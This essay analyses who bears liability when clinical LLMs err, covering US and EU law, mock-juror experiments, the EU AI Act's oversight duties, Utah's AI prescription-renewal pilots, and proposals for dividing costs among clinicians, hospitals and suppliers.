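| Hospital | Which product it buys, what the tool may do, how much time staff have for review |
| Clinician | Whether to accept, edit or reject the draft |

If a progress note omits three liters of retained fluid, the model may have left it out, the product may never have retrieved the fluid chart, or the hospital may not have connected that chart to the tool. The physician may also have had time to check and not done so. A patient's lawyer would have to find out which of these happened.

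### Liability in the United States

Injured patients in the United States rely mostly on ordinary state law. To win a malpractice case, a patient has to show that the clinician owed them care, that the care fell below what a reasonably careful clinician would have given, and that this caused an injury. The same standard applies when an LLM advises the clinician. A physician who follows an LLM's advice to give the wrong dose is negligent if a careful colleague would have noticed the mistake, but rejecting good advice is not negligent if the decision was reasonable at the time.

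Hospitals generally answer for their employees' negligence. They can also be negligent themselves, for example by buying an unsuitable tool, ignoring reports of errors or leaving staff no time to check its output.

Developers are harder to sue. Manufacturers have to pay for injuries from defective products, but courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review, though most AI devices reach the market by an easier route. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer usually meets its duty to warn by warning the physician instead of the patient. This doctrine fits levels 2 and 3, but a developer could hardly rely on it at level 4, where there is no physician to pass on a warning.

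Contracts can also change who pays for an AI tool's errors. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha, who reviewed more than 800 tort cases involving software for a 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, advise hospitals to negotiate these terms before buying a tool.

Courts have decided few cases similar to those that clinical LLMs might raise. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a patient suffered brain damage after gallbladder surgery. Her lawyers argued that the design of the hospital's ordering software kept the surgeon's order for oxygen monitoring from working as intended. The trial court ruled for the software company, but a federal appeals court reversed because a jury could reasonably find the design at fault. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the company behind a companion chatbot after a teenager's suicide. The parties later agreed to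 settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. Both rulings make it easier to bring claims against software companies, but neither shows how a court would divide the blame for a faulty AI draft that a physician signed.

### Experiments with mock jurors

Because real verdicts are scarce, researchers have asked the public to judge invented cases. In a 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues, 2,000 US adults read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a physician chose a drug dose. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one. When the AI recommended the standard dose, physicians who followed it were less likely to be blamed than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, rejecting it did not similarly reduce the likelihood of blame.

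Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table shows how many thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants were harsher when the AI had been right. A physician who knows this has a legal reason to agree with the AI. This pressure could help where clinicians ignore too much good advice, as the kidney specialists did with GPT-5. It would also weaken the safeguard that level 3 is supposed to provide, because a physician afraid to disagree will let more errors through.

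Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, which could soften or strengthen these reactions. The second experiment was also about image analysis, where a missed finding is visible afterward. Jurors might find it harder to blame a physician for one wrong sentence in a long LLM draft.

### Liability in the European Union

EU member states mostly set their own liability rules for clinicians and hospitals, and these rules generally depend on fault or on the contract with the patient. The EU sets common rules for manufacturers, and a new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

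The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Patients have to prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the finished product, so a patient harmed by an AI scribe could have a claim against the developer of the LLM inside it. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by updates under their control.

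These rules suit LLMs better than US law does, because a patient can sue without first identifying which company's engineers made the mistake. They still leave a gap, since a model can be wrong in a particular case without being legally defective, just as a good drug can have side effects. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, including claims against those who use AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

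### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates how companies build AI systems and how organizations use them, not who compensates a patient. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
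- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and report serious incidents. These duties closely match the ICU study's conditions for levels 2 and 3, but the Act assigns them to suppliers and hospitals, while the study presents them as conditions for holding clinicians responsible.

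The Act requires oversight proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It does not require a person to approve every output, so level 4 remains possible. The Act also sets no minimum time for review. A hospital could train its physicians, give them authority to reject drafts and still leave them 90 seconds per note, though a regulator might not accept that as sufficient support.

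Whether a clinical LLM is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an independent body has to assess the device before sale. EU device rules require this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The table applies these rules to some typical uses.

| Use | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
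| Suggesting a diagnosis or drug dose | Yes | Medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Drafting a progress note with a diagnosis and an antibiotic | Yes | Some of the draft informs treatment |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Yes | The Act names emergency triage |
| Transcribing a consultation | Usually not | No medical purpose of its own |
| General chatbot that a physician opens in a browser | Usually not | Its developer does not offer it for diagnosis or treatment |

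The last row is a weak point because a physician may ask the chatbot for a dose anyway. A hospital that officially adopts a general model for a high-risk use can take on the supplier's duties under the Act. It is less clear whether a hospital does so if it merely fails to stop its staff from using the model that way.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, as National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for uses the Act names, such as emergency triage, now start on December 2, 2027, and those for medical devices on August 2, 2028. The Commission has also proposed that these duties no longer apply directly to medical devices. Meanwhile, device law still requires manufacturers to manage risks and monitor their products after sale. But unlike Article 14, it does not specify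 what the overseer must be able to do, so until 2028 a physician who has no time to review drafts will have less law to cite.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone further than either legal system by letting a company test software meant to renew prescriptions without a physician's approval. Its law lets a state office temporarily suspend particular rules while a company tries out an AI product. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signaled it would not intervene.

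Doctronic runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with physicians. Its contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), is titled a draft but was signed in October 2025, and the program started in January 2026. The software can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

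The contract's drug list has 192 entries, including blood pressure drugs, statins, antidepressants, birth control pills and a few vitamins. It also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones.

Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or label. The software compares the prescription with Surescripts, a national network for prescription data, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It sends unclear cases to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can ask for one too. Review by physicians decreases in three phases:

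| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Closest teaming level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterward | 4, with a full audit |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | 4 |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a different account of phase 2, in which only 10% of cases are checked, which would be a much weaker safeguard. The contract lists measures such as agreement between physicians and the software, but sets no score the software must reach before the next phase.

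The number of patients is also small for detecting rare errors. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If they found none among all 1,250, the upper limit would be about 0.24%, or 240 dangerous renewals in every 100,000.

### Published results

According to Fierce Healthcare, the program was still in phase 1 in August. In April, a physician still had to approve each renewal, although Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* reported that month that the software was renewing prescriptions without human oversight.

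According to Utah's published results for the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%, which a second physician then reviewed. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

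The 91% is the more cautious figure, because counting approval by either physician can only raise the rate. In 1,000 requests, the software would recommend 720 renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and neither physician would approve about 22. Some of those 22 patients might only have needed a blood test, so the renewals were not necessarily dangerous errors. Physicians considered 31% of the software's referrals to them overly cautious, but it is good for a new system to err toward caution.

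However, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal by the information the software had gathered. If a patient never mentioned fainting, a physician reading the transcript would not know about it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to the health record kept by a patient's in-person provider. It weighs the benefits against the fact that clinicians often have little information when they renew prescriptions themselves. The state has also begun an independent review of the results.

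The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's early status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident in about the first three months. An outside team that tried to misuse the software found vulnerabilities, but the office thought they posed little risk to ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

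### Who is liable in Utah

The contract leaves patients free to seek any legal remedy from Doctronic, and Doctronic must cover claims against the two state agencies involved. Each renewal still carries a prescriber's name. Utah has promised not to discipline a prescriber who only lends their name and has no direct contact with the patient. But the promise applies only to licensing rules, so a patient could presumably still sue that prescriber.

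This comes close to what Bienefeld and colleagues recommend, since the state has freed a clinician who lacks control from one kind of responsibility and made the company answer for its software. But the right to sue is worth little if the company cannot pay or the court finds no legal basis for the claim. The contract requires the company to have adequate financial resources but sets no minimum level of insurance. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reports that Doctronic says it has an AI malpractice policy. In the same article, Mello explains that courts have not yet settled whether such a company bears the responsibility a prescribing doctor normally would.

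### Critics and defenders

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. On April 20, 11 of its 14 members asked for an immediate suspension, arguing that a prescription renewal is also a chance to reassess the patient. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave Straight Arrow News the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash that the drug may have caused.

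In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused to suspend the program because a physician was reviewing every renewal. This review answers the board's objection for phase 1, but the board also worried about what would happen after the review ended. The officials added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel it at any time.

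Defenders also point to the harm to patients who run out of medicine. Doctronic's proposal describes primary care shortages in all but five of Utah's counties, and notes that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. If so, the software's questions may be more thorough than current practice. To show that patients benefit, the state would have to compare patients who use the software with similar patients who renew in the usual way, and count missed doses, side effects and hospital visits.

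Mello has also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted product without the scrutiny it received at the start. Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that they could adjust the software to approve more requests and hoped to add drugs such as injectables once the software had proved safe. Either change would make the earlier results less relevant.

Utah has since responded to some of the criticism. Fierce Healthcare reports that the office formed a working group with the board. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that in October the state announced agreements with two large health systems and oversight by outside evaluators. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) adds that Utah removed two drugs from Doctronic's list.

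The state has also let AI start treatment. Nolla Health's app can prescribe eight topical acne medicines. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 400 afterward, then at least 10% each month. These prescriptions also carry a clinician's name, although no clinician writes them. A resident physician in the ICU study said AI must never start a therapy by itself, but an acne cream is far less dangerous than most ICU drugs. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two other pilots, which cover prescription refills and exercise plans for pelvic floor problems.

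Utah's experience provides little evidence about prescribing in an ICU. A stable patient who has taken the same statin for years can wait a few days while a physician looks into a doubtful case, but in an ICU, doses can change hourly and a wrong one can kill the patient before anyone audits it.

### Oversight after launch

Utah requires monthly reports, but hospitals that buy AI tools often have no regulator asking for results. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

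The review does not establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight ends once the software goes live. Researchers often write up a project around the time it launches, and may not mention existing committees or error reports. The twelve studies also cover a small and probably unrepresentative sample of hospitals.

In 2024 data from the American Hospital Association, roughly four in five US hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored it after installation. But a hospital can say this even if its IT department only checks once a year that the software runs. In 2023 data that Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed, only 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias. These surveys mostly cover narrow predictors, which are easier to monitor than LLMs.

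It is therefore likely that many hospitals do some monitoring, but few can show that clinicians' observations lead to changes. This weakens the case for holding clinicians responsible. A nurse who reports the same wrong allergy three times and sees no correction has no control over the tool, even if she can reject each draft.

### Three ways to assign the cost

Clinicians could remain liable at levels 2 and 3, provided the hospital guarantees them time and tools for review. They would still have a reason to read carefully, and patients would have a familiar person to hold responsible. The guarantee has to be specific, such as six minutes per discharge summary and a link from each claim to the record. If the hospital does not provide this, it should be liable itself. Even with the guarantee, the arrangement is fair only for errors that a careful reader could find, and experiments with planted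 errors suggest that physicians miss many of them.

For functions at level 4, the software supplier is the better party to hold liable. Only the supplier can correct an error across every hospital at once, and having to pay for injuries gives it a reason to send doubtful cases to a physician. The hospital should still answer for using the software on the wrong patients or ignoring warnings. Supplier liability could drive small companies out of the market or leave patients with claims against a bankrupt company, so a state that permits level 4 should require suppliers to carry a minimum amount of insurance. Insurers would then want error rates before setting a price, which might produce better monitoring than a voluntary promise.

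A compensation fund could pay injured patients without requiring proof of fault. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. If one AI renewal in 200,000 caused an injury and the average payment were $300,000, a charge of $1.50 per renewal would cover the payments. Patients would get money sooner, and physicians would have less reason to follow AI advice defensively.

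But a fund that charges everyone the same removes much of the incentive to build safer software. Its administrators also have to decide which injuries AI caused. That may be manageable for an outpatient who received the wrong drug, but much harder for an ICU patient with three failing organs. And it would be odd if a patient could collect from the fund for an AI's wrong dose but had to sue for years over the same mistake by a physician.

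The cost of prevention is a useful guide to dividing liability between hospitals and suppliers. Suppose two more minutes of review cost $6 per note and prevent one injury in every 20,000 notes, and that each injury costs $400,000. The review then avoids an average of $20 in injury costs per note, so a hospital that refuses to pay for it should be liable. If the supplier could prevent the same injuries for ten cents per note by copying allergies directly from the record, the supplier should bear the cost instead.

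The best arrangement for now is probably for clinicians and hospitals to share liability at levels 2 and 3, and for suppliers to be liable at level 4, with compulsory insurance. A fund makes more sense later, if courts prove too slow or injuries too hard to trace. Any of these requires the hospital to keep the original draft, the model version, the sources the tool retrieved and the clinician's changes. Without those records, a court could not tell whether the person who signed the note made the mistake.
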